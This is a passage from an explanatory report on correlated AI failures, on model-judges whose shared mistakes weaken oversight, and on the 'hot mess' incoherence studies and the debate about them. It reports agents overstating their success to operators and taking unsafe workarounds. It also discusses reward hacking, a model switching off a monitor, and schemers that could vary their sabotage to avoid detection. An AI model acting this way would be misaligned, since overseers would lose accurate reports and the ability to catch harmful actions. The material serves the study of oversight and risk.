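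Without the influence-seeking systems, the scenario is a cascade of failures in brittle machines. It could still kill a great many people if food, water or medicine ran out, but it would not by itself put anyone or anything else in control. One objection to the version with influence-seeking systems is that those with the most influence have the most to lose from a collapse, so they have a reason to prevent one unless they expect to do better afterwards.

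One commenter on the 2019 post suggested that a language model's noisy answers would protect people, because the model could not stick to a wrong policy forever. Another replied that if randomness prevents a model from carrying out long-term plans, "it's safe only because it's weak". Both comments concern plans, but a cascade of lapses needs no plan, so noise gives no such protection against it.

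Sienicki and Sienicki analyse accidental catastrophe more generally, where "accidental" means that nobody intended the harm. This includes harm from systems that do exactly what their objective rewards, like the boat-racing system that went round in circles for points. Even a measure that usually tracks the real aim, such as a customer rating, may stop tracking it once a system optimizes it hard.

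A mistake in the objective is tolerable if it is small for every action available to the system. Suppose the score differs from the designer's true evaluation by at most ε for every action. The score may then overrate the chosen action by up to ε and underrate the best one by up to ε, so the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best. If the mistake is small only for the actions that testers tried, a capable optimizer may find another for which it is very large.

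They also distinguish two ways for a failure to become widespread. In a common-mode failure, such as correlated lapses, the same weakness affects many services at once. In propagation, one failure causes the next, for instance when a power cut takes down the telephone network. The failures can then reinforce each other, because engineers without telephones take longer to restore the power. Governments may still have the equipment and expertise to respond but be unable to coordinate them.

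In this account, the early steps can all be reversible, as long as they happen faster than repairs until the damage reaches something that people cannot restore. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for that last step, and point out that failing to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible. They give no probabilities. Their standard for an existential outcome is higher than mass death, which is a catastrophe as this report uses the word, even if society later recovers.

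### How often models make the same mistake

The worked example assumed that a trigger makes half the agents lapse. If companies use models from different developers, which do not share weights, that fraction might be much smaller. Researchers have begun to test this by comparing the models' wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong answers. On the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

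Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for developer and design. The most extreme case was one model from Google and one from Writer, companies with no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those.

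Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates that any sensible firm would reject, so the models' shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

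Work from 2026 suggests that newer models still have a lot in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question. Their score for shared failure is 0 when two models agree on wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they agree as much as possible. The chance estimate accounts for some wrong answers attracting most models.

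One study measured how different two models are by compressing pairs of their answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. Two texts compress better together if they share patterns, and the study corrected for patterns that come merely from how often each character appears. The shared-failure score averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the most different, which is 48% lower but still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers are easier to notice but barely predicted the score, which was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the furthest apart.

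Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

### When models check other models

Shared mistakes matter most where people use one model to catch the errors of another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this using their own measure of similarity. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

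similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between A and B count as similar even if their top choices differ.

They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge that shares a misconception with another model will accept answers based on it. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

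Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers usually improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand. Across 130 models, they found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This tendency was only slightly stronger on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of it. If this trend continues, AI oversight will become less independent as people rely on it more.

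Frontier models in 2026 fit this trend. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between two Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight judge was 0.07.

By a standard formula, n equally reliable judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Six leading models with an average correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and a thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.3. The formula treats the judges' errors as numbers to average, so it is only a rough guide to how often they all miss the same dangerous action.

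### From wrong answers to dangerous actions

These results help to estimate f, the fraction of agents that lapse when they all meet the same trigger, but not q, how often such a trigger occurs. Two models that share many misconceptions may still never lapse on the same day, because they are doing different work. Lapses coincide only when the same kind of difficulty reaches many agents at about the same time.

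The test results need careful interpretation even as estimates of f. Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, which doesn't tell us how often both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate could both be wrong on 10% of questions or on none. Lapses can also coincide without being alike. For example, one agent might shut a valve that it should have opened while another ignores an alarm, leaving the plant with two different problems at the same time.

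Models sometimes agree on an answer marked wrong because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the questions in a large test on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and in six of those seven cases the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. These questions were exceptional, but they show that strong agreement can mean the models are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from two companies share some confident errors, but the sample had only 12 questions that both got wrong.

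Answering multiple-choice questions differs from working as an agent because an agent can look things up, check its work and try again, and the software around it may refuse a bad command. An agent can also do harm in ways that no list of options includes. Both Kim et al. and Goel et al. note that their tests cover only part of what models do.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) placed 16 models in simulated workplaces and introduced faults. On average, agents mishandled a fault in about half of runs, for example by repeating an action without checking whether it had already worked. About 41% of those runs produced a duplicate effect. If a million agents met the same fault at once while making payments, these rates would imply about 200,000 double payments. That would be a serious nuisance, but banks can reverse payments.

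The same experiments also tested several hazards at once. Unintended damage occurred in 20% of these runs, compared with 1.5% of runs without hazards. Most of this came from one hazard, which alone produced damage in 25% of runs, so the other hazards did not multiply the damage. But agents also overstated their success in 61% of the combined runs, up from 27%. Operators could therefore receive the most misleading reports in a crisis, when they most need accurate ones.

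In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), agents sometimes responded to harmless errors in their environment with unsafe workarounds, even though nobody was attacking them or asking for harm. This happened with models of different sizes and from different companies. An ordinary outage could therefore lead several models to take unsafe actions at the same time, as well as to make mistakes. There is little evidence on how this varies between models, because most of the runs used the GPT-5 family.

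The closest test of agents acting together comes from simulated financial markets, where many agents respond to the same news at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that when the information was misleading, markets with language-model agents had five to seven times the tracking error (how far prices stray from where they should be) of markets with only random traders. The agents failed in sync, and the paper concludes that using more models from more companies would not address the main cause. A shared mistake in a market is harmful partly because it affects everyone through prices. Agents doing separate tasks, such as booking dentists' appointments, would not affect each other in this way.

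### What a mix of models buys

Suppose the million agents come from four developers instead of one, with 250,000 agents each. Each developer's agents have their own trigger, which still has a 2 in a million chance of occurring each day and makes half of them lapse. The average is still one lapse a day. The chance of a bad day in a given year rises from about 0.07% to 0.29%, but a bad day now almost certainly means 125,000 lapses instead of 500,000. It is practically impossible for all four triggers to occur on the same day.

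A mix of developers therefore makes serious failures more frequent but smaller. This is better if society can cope with 125,000 simultaneous lapses but not with half a million, particularly if the agents that still work can take over from those that have failed. A mix protects best against causes within one company, such as a faulty update, a stolen password or a flaw in one model's training.

Having several developers does not protect against causes outside any one company. Suppose that a tenth of each developer's triggers affect all four developers at once, perhaps because their agents use the same cloud service or share a misconception about the same unusual event. The chance of half a million lapses on one day is then about 0.007% a year. That is a tenth of the chance with a single developer, but far higher than the near-zero chance with four independent ones. Adding more developers would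 not reduce it further; people would have to find and remove the shared causes.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses two recent studies of correlated failure in which diversity helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

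Choosing models for diversity can also mean using worse ones. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms found the best applicants when they all used the latest models, although these made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did. A hospital might reasonably prefer two excellent monitors that share some blind spots to one excellent and one poor monitor that share none.

One model can back up another only if the two respond differently to the same strain, an idea that Tieman and Markou draw from ecology. Two species of bee may pollinate the same orchard, but the second is a safeguard against a cold spring only if it tolerates cold. Likewise, a second AI system is a useful backup for a waterworks only if it still works in the conditions that disable the first. Trained staff with manual controls, if they have kept in practice, may fail in quite different ways from any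 language model.

Using different models gives less protection against bouts of goal pursuit, because a single instance could do the harm, and each extra model that operators connect to dangerous equipment adds another source of bouts. A different model is more useful as a monitor, since it may notice misbehavior that a copy of the same model would miss.

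## Survey evidence: are more intelligent things judged less coherent?

The classical argument assumes that machines will pursue their goals more consistently as they become more intelligent. In March 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, published an essay proposing the opposite. To test the idea, he asked acquaintances to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models.

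### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that greater intelligence usually goes with less coherent behaviour. He argued that the fear of a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal assumes the machine will be "supercoherent", or much more coherent than any person or human institution. He doubted this because people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and small changes in the prompt's wording or the random seed could make them do something else.

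His more general reason was that pursuing only one goal severely restricts a system's behaviour, and he expected this restriction to become harder to satisfy as systems grew more intelligent and so more complex. Training does not guarantee that a system will pursue a single goal either. Developers train a language model to predict text and then use it for other work, where it is unclear what, if anything, the model is optimizing. In reinforcement learning, the target often shifts, for instance because developers train several interacting models at once.

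If the theory holds for AI, a system is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal with superhuman ability. Sohl-Dickstein expected harms more like industrial accidents or misinformation, and thought they would be less likely to take people by surprise. A supercoherent system might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests, whereas people would notice an incoherent one at every stage of its development. It is plausible that people would notice frequent mistakes, but not correlated lapses with a rare trigger.

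"Speculative but interesting" was the verdict in Marginal Revolution's *Are smarter entities more coherent?* (2023), a short notice on an economics blog.

### How the survey worked

Fourteen people took part, by email or chat. All had a doctorate or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists: one of well-known machine-learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of human institutions, such as companies and governments. The lists came to 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also ranked by intelligence, so 14 people filled 15 roles. (In their 2026 study, Hägele and colleagues give the number of participants as 15.)

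The intelligence group had to judge capability and ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity uses its intelligence. The coherence group received a single question in three wordings:

- How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a coherent and self-consistent set of goals?
- How far is it from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

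For machine-learning models, the group had to consider behaviour in use and not during training.

To avoid steering the results, Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis, let them choose the entities, and shuffled the starting order for each rater. No one ranked both intelligence and coherence, so the raters had no reason to think about how the two might be related. The person who listed humans was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as stupid, so that list ran from about average intelligence upwards. It also included fictional characters, which Sohl-Dickstein agreed in advance to analyse separately, but the rankings of these characters were too inconsistent to interpret.

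He then averaged each entity's position across the raters.

### The rankings

Within each category (living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models), the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent. The pattern was weaker for organizations.

At the same judged intelligence, the raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain the difference, because extra intelligence lasts in a species only if it helps its members survive and reproduce. Organizations may owe their coherence to internal rules that direct many people towards one goal. If so, he wrote, developers of large AI systems might do better building frameworks in which many models work together than making each model more powerful.

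However, comparisons across categories are shaky. One rater had no other way to compare organizations with individual people, so they ranked every organization higher because organizations are made of people. A reader in the essay's forum thread, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, reported that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

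The same reader saw little sign of the pattern among the humans alone. This may be partly because the list left out people of below-average intelligence, and a narrow range makes any trend harder to see.

In 2026, Hägele and colleagues presented the rankings next to their own measurements of language models, as further evidence that more intelligent systems are often less coherent. They reversed the coherence rankings and labelled the result "error-incoherence". But Sohl-Dickstein had not asked the raters how much of an entity's error varies between attempts, a question that is hard to answer for an oak tree or a government. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this use of the survey "unserious". The summary on Anthropic's website more carefully describes the rankings as subjective judgements by experts.

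### What did the raters mean by "coherent"?

The raters largely agreed about which entities were more intelligent but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reported this himself and suspected that they had understood the question differently. The trend was large compared with the statistical uncertainty in the averages, so one or two odd rankings probably did not produce it, but the raters may still have been answering different questions. If three raters put a company near the bottom because it has hundreds of aims, and three put it near the top because its departments work well together, the average would be in the middle, where none of them placed it.

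The wording of the question encourages such a split. One participant in the 2026 forum debate argued that asking about a fixed utility function or a self-consistent set of goals makes people think of an agent that wants one specific thing. By that standard, a thermostat can be more coherent than Google. Asking about self-undermining behaviour makes people think of efforts that work against each other, as when someone keeps making and breaking the same resolution without ever trying a different approach. An agent with many complicated aims could do badly by the first standard and still waste very little effort.

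Simple things may also look coherent only because we see them in conditions that suit them. A thermostat, for example, keeps the heating on while the window is open. A commenter on the 2023 thread imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it needs water, but it still seems coherent because its usual behaviour is easy to describe. Another commenter pointed out that a ball rolling downhill is well described as minimizing its potential energy. In that sense the ball is very coherent, but it will not go around a wall in its path.

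More intelligent agents can do more things, so their behavior is harder to describe, and their mistakes can look like disarray even when they do well overall. A person who leaves the window open with the heating on seems muddled, but a thermostat that keeps heating the same room does not. More intelligent agents also have more goals and more ways of reaching them, so an observer may find them unpredictable even if they are more goal-directed than simpler agents. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that this could explain his result, since crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but we understand less of what crows do.

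The choice of entities might also have created part of the pattern. As another commenter noted, people list organizations they have heard of, and an organization can become well known by being either intelligent or coherent. Suppose the two qualities are unrelated among 400 organizations, so that 100 have both, 100 are only intelligent, 100 are only coherent and 100 are neither. If people haven't heard of the 100 that are neither, all 100 of the remaining unintelligent organizations are coherent, but only half of the 200 intelligent ones are. Intelligence would then seem to reduce coherence even though the two are unrelated. The commenter did not think this applied to the animals and plants, but it could apply to the well-known machine-learning models.

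### Incoherence and the power to do harm

Even if the rankings are right, they do not show that more intelligent systems are less dangerous. People are less consistent than amoebas but kill them without noticing. Several commenters made similar points using the kinds of entities the raters compared. The US Congress may belong near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes binding laws. AlphaGo may be less coherent than a simple image classifier, but it still beat the world's best Go players.

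Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this objection. Like the commenter who proposed "general competence", he multiplied capability by coherence and accepted that an entity might become more effective even as its coherence fell. He thought researchers could and should test this experimentally.

His survey could not settle the matter, because he had told the intelligence raters to disregard how effectively each entity uses its intelligence. Combining the two rankings would not reveal effectiveness either, because a ranking shows only the order of the entities, not how much more capable one is than the next. A survey more relevant to risk would have asked how good each entity is at getting what it wants, or how much damage it could do. He suggested a question about damage for future surveys.

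He wrote in the essay that work on alignment remains important, and he named several disasters that he found at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence, including a world war in which all sides use AI to target civilians with weapons of mass destruction. He later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible scenario.

### Raters who knew the author

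The participants were volunteers who knew Sohl-Dickstein personally, which he hoped would make them careful. They were experts in brains or machine learning, so they had some basis for judging both animals and AI models. But people from one professional circle may share assumptions, and some could have guessed what result he expected because the question's wording included both utility functions and hot messes. He called the survey a pilot, described its results as suggestive, and published the anonymized data so that others could check his analysis.

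He also proposed a better version that would recruit a broader group, register the hypotheses in advance and vary the definition of coherence to see whether the result changed. Sorting 60 items is slow, and each item's position depends on what else is in the list, so he suggested asking people to compare two at a time, such as whether an ostrich is smarter than an ant. Many such results could be combined into a score for each entity, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

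He thinks it would be better still to replace opinions with measurements. For an animal or an organization, researchers could estimate how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction or to the organization's mission. The estimates would depend heavily on how they classified borderline activities, such as play in animals or fundraising in charities. For a machine-learning model, they could measure how much its performance changes when they slightly alter the task or retrain it from a different random starting point.

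### From sixty entities to future machines

The survey is most informative about how people use the word "coherent". On average, the small group of scientists surveyed applied it more readily to things whose behaviour is easy to sum up. That may explain some of the misunderstanding between the two sides. A reader told that advanced AI will be coherent may imagine something as single-minded as a thermostat and find the idea absurd. Many people who worry about AI mean by "coherent" only that a system will be good at achieving things. One commenter wrote that human levels of coherence would be enough for a takeover.

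The rankings are a weak guide to future systems because the trend may not continue. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that intelligent enough entities might examine their own behaviour and make it more consistent, as people perhaps do when they found organizations with a clear mission. He proposed watching for this because the classical danger would become more worrying if coherence began to rise with intelligence. One commenter expected such a change only well above the level of an average human, in which case rankings of ants, companies and the AI models of 2023 would be little help in predicting it.

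The gaps between categories are another reason for caution. If living creatures and machine-learning models judged similarly intelligent can differ so much in coherence, a new kind of machine might not resemble either. The models that raters compared included ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and one commenter doubted that anyone could say what it wants. Developers now train agents to keep working on long software tasks, which rewards a kind of consistency that classifying images does not require.

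## Experiments on whether model errors are random or systematic

The survey relied on scientists' impressions of coherence, but Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure it. They gave language models the same tasks many times and checked whether the mistakes repeated. A model that makes the same mistake every time may be following a wrong goal or may simply have learned something false, while one that goes wrong differently each time is closer to the "hot mess" of Sohl-Dickstein's essay.

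### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale that shows 71 kg half the time and 75 kg the other half. The average reading is 73 kg, which is 3 kg too high. This consistent part of the error is the bias. The readings also fall 2 kg either side of their own average, and the average of those squared distances, here 4, is the variance. The average squared error is (1² + 5²)/2 = 13, which is the squared bias plus the variance, 9 + 4. This relation always holds:

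error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the part of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

For the scale, the score is 4/13, or about 0.31. A score of 0 means every attempt misses in the same way, while a score near 1 means the attempts miss in different directions but their average is almost right.

Each answer to a multiple-choice question becomes a list of numbers, one for each option. If A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Any wrong pick has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on the right option and by 1 on the wrong one. Averaging the lists over many attempts gives the fraction of attempts in which the model picked each option. The bias² is the squared distance from that average to the target, and the variance is the rest of the average squared error.

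### Rare defections look like noise

Here is how four imaginary models would score on one question with four options:

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, errors spread evenly over the other three options | 0.02 | 0.00013 | 0.01987 | 0.993 |
| Right 99% of the time, always errs towards the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
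| Guesses at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always picks the same wrong option when it errs has an average answer of (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0). Its bias² is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, and its error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The variance is the remaining 0.0198, or 99% of the error.

Suppose a model is asked what an agent should do about a monitoring program that slows down its work. The right answer is to leave it running, and one of the three wrong answers is to switch it off. Two models each answer wrongly in 10,000 of a million runs. One always chooses to switch the monitor off. The other spreads its errors evenly, so it switches the monitor off about 3,300 times and makes two other kinds of mistake, which may be harmless, the rest of the time. Their scores differ by 0.003, so the measure barely distinguishes random errors from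 a rare but consistent defection.

More generally, if a model is wrong with probability p, its score is 1 − p if all its errors fall on one option and 1 − 2p/3 if they are spread evenly over three. Both scores are close to 1 when p is small. The gap is wide only for models that are usually wrong, such as at p = 0.9, where the scores are 0.1 and 0.4.

For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded whether each automatic test passed or failed in each run, so different failures of the same test count as the same outcome. If a test passes in a share q of the runs, the error is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the score for that test, variance divided by error, is q. An agent that passes a test in 29 of 30 runs scores 0.97, whether the one failure came from a typo or from sabotage. A high score on SWE-bench means that the agent mostly fails tests it can usually pass, but it doesn't tell us whether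 the failures had anything in common.

### The tasks and the models

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). They also used the 500 software tasks in a checked version of SWE-bench and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals. For a more controlled test, they trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

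The experiments mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They also used Gemma 3 and Llama 3 to study the effect of model size. These models were current when the group did the work in summer 2025, but developers have since released several more generations.

For GPQA and MMLU, the models attempted each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so the answers varied partly because of the prompt and partly by chance. In the main results, the leading models gave a probability for each option instead of picking one. The main charts use a measure related to squared error that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but squared error produced the same patterns.

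Overall scores settle after about 30 attempts, although scores for single questions may not. Thirty attempts are too few to find rare behaviour reliably. If a model does something harmful in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing it in 30 attempts is about 26%. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.3%.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rises with the amount of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how many tokens a model spent on them, and error-incoherence was highest where the reasoning was longest. This held for every model and task they tried, including SWE-bench, where they counted the agent's actions instead. On the multiple-choice questions, bias and variance were both larger when the reasoning was long, but variance grew faster.

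The open-ended versions of the safety questions had no answer options to count, so a program turned each of the 30 answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the spread was measured by how far these lists lay from their average. With a few exceptions, the answers spread out more as the reasoning got longer. A model's opinion about being disconnected is thus less settled after longer reasoning, at least in a questionnaire.

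Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, the researchers split attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

A second critic on the forum where the study drew its first objections accepted the correlation but doubted that this comparison removes the problem. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one could support any of the four. For example, a chemistry question might have an obvious rule of thumb that leads quickly to option A, and several complicated considerations that lead to other options. Attempts that worked through those considerations would then give more scattered answers, whoever made them. The pattern would come from the question, and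 we would learn little about the models from it.

This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning *causes* inconsistency, but it matters less for predicting how models will fail. If long problems make anyone's answers vary, models will still fail inconsistently on them.

Error-incoherence did not have to rise with length, although another commenter thought the result was trivial because models make more mistakes on complex tasks and the variance measures mistakes. On a single question, more frequent mistakes lower error-incoherence. Under both formulas above, a model that is wrong half the time is less error-incoherent than one that is wrong 1% of the time.

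Some companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls roughly how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with larger budgets are better at noticing mistakes and backtracking. The reduction in error-incoherence was small compared with the increase that occurred when a model happened to reason longer than usual.

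### Larger models

In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less error-incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions but more error-incoherent on the hardest ones. Questions counted as hard if the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them for a long time. As the models got larger, their bias shrank at about the same rate on all the questions, but their variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

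Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, while a larger model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3. The larger model has less of both and half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.6 instead of 0.4 because variance makes up a larger share of its error.

The experiment with imitation optimizers showed the strongest trend with model size. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of an ordinary program that descended a bowl-shaped function of four variables in small steps. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network used for language models, to predict the next step from the current position. The transformers ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each one then generated 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, and larger models followed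 the correct path for longer. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

In this experiment the models always took the most probable token, so the variance comes from differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts from the same one. The training data also contained a correct step towards the right goal at every position. A language model gets much less direct information about what its developers want, so it may not learn the goal first.

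In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objected that the smaller transformers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from a capable system aiming at something else. RobertM also thought the study's abstract emphasized the wrong results. The abstract reported that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. For instance, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. RobertM's own first summary went too far in the other direction and was corrected after a commenter pointed out that the leading models showed no clear order.

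### Replies and revisions

The researchers argued that models would not steadily pursue one fixed goal without considerable effort by their developers. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step, and very few of all possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one fixed goal. RobertM replied with a counterargument written by Claude Opus 4.5 that very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, yet training has produced many that do.

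A coauthor of the study agreed with the passage and said the point was that developers have to work hard for any interesting property, and that the question is which ones they get first. RobertM, like the defenders of the classical view, thought companies were already working hard for coherence. The coauthor replied that companies try to reduce total error but do little to influence whether the remaining error is bias or variance.

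They also disagreed about how far to trust the trends. RobertM saw almost no evidence in the study about systems much more capable than people. The author expected measured trends to predict such systems better than thought experiments do, because trends found in tiny models have often continued to hold in today's largest ones. This argument is somewhat convincing for reasoning length, where the trend is consistent, but less so for model size, where the study found no single trend.

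The research group then revised the paper and the blog post that announced it. They changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and clarified in the post that the measure concerns what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. They replaced a heading about "supercoherence" with a plainer statement that scale does not make errors more coherent. The post had presented the results as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and the group changed this to "a piece of evidence". They also replaced a warning that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" with a paragraph on the limits of the method. One author apologized, saying that the group had prepared the post much more hastily than the paper and that parts of it were sloppy.

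*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, written by a frequent user of coding agents, distinguishes three causes of harmful actions. An agent may lose track of an important instruction after thousands of tokens of other work. It may never look for information that would have revealed a danger, even though one command would have found it. Or it may understand the situation and choose wrongly because its values are wrong.

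To tell these causes apart, the post proposes repeating the vital instruction just before the decision and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Failures that persist would probably come from the agent's values. The author expects these to be rare and lost instructions to explain most of the rise with length, but gives no results. The proposal is useful because the first two causes produce lapses, whereas wrong values could lead the agent to pursue a goal for a time, and error-incoherence does not distinguish between these outcomes.

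### Would a schemer show up as bias?

RobertM complained that the study "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, systems that hide a harmful goal and behave well until they have a good chance of achieving it. The author disagreed, arguing that a schemer fits easily into the framework because it will consistently bring about a specific outcome that people don't want. Its failures would therefore be mostly bias.

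A schemer's behavior would look systematic if we could repeat history 30 times and watch it win each time, but not in the tests that the researchers ran. A schemer that suspects it is being tested has every reason to answer correctly, so any errors it makes will be honest mistakes, as scattered as any other model's, and will not reveal its goal. A schemer that defects in 1% of runs, whether by chance or because it is waiting for rare conditions, gets the incoherence score of 0.99 shown in the table. A schemer that wants its sabotage to look accidental could vary its mistakes and score even higher.

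If a schemer defected nearly every time it saw a particular cue, and the researchers included that cue among their questions, the measure would show a large bias on that question. But the score alone would not distinguish a schemer from a model with a mistaken belief.

RobertM also asked why a high score should reassure anyone that a model won't pursue harmful goals. The author thought it was much better for errors to be mostly random, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would differ from one instance to another and change over time. But a high score does not guarantee this. In the table, a model whose defections all go to the same option scores 0.99, and its 10,000 defecting runs in a million would all pursue the same thing.

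One commenter defended the study on different grounds. A model that was very good at achieving goals but had the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, because it would use the best means to that goal. A model that picked a new goal at random in each run would have to retain that goal throughout the task, and would behave erratically if it easily lost track of it. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against a highly capable system with a fixed wrong goal. The commenter called this evidence "extremely weak", which seems right. It applies to systems that pursue stable goals, but doesn't count against a model pursuing a goal for a short time, because an instance can easily keep a goal in its context for a few hours.

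### Badly specified objectives

The study's framework also has a place for the oldest worry about AI systems, that people will train them towards the wrong thing. The researchers divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias (mesa) + bias (spec)

The first part, "mesa", is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective. The name comes from "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer and may have its own goal. The second part, "spec" for specification, is how far the training objective departs from what people intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get high ratings from users. If the chatbot fails to please them, it departs from the training objective. If it pleases them with flattery when the company wanted honest advice, the objective was badly specified.

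The study's tasks had almost no specification error, because the correct answer to an exam question is what people want. The researchers expect this to change when objectives are badly specified. As models become more capable, the variance and the departure from the training objective should both shrink towards zero, but the error from a flawed objective will remain. For example, suppose the variance and the departure from the objective each contribute 0.10 to the error and the flaw contributes 0.02, or about 9% of the total. If greater capability makes the first two a hundred times smaller, the flaw's share rises to about 91%.

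This expectation makes the rest of the study less reassuring. If a system's remaining error is mostly a flaw in its objective, it will pursue the wrong thing consistently and well, as a stable optimizer would. Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. Their prediction about industrial accidents does not cover goals that people trained for, even badly chosen ones.

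### Newer models

Nobody seems to have applied the same measure to 2026 models, but several groups have run newer models repeatedly on the same tasks, and their findings are mixed.

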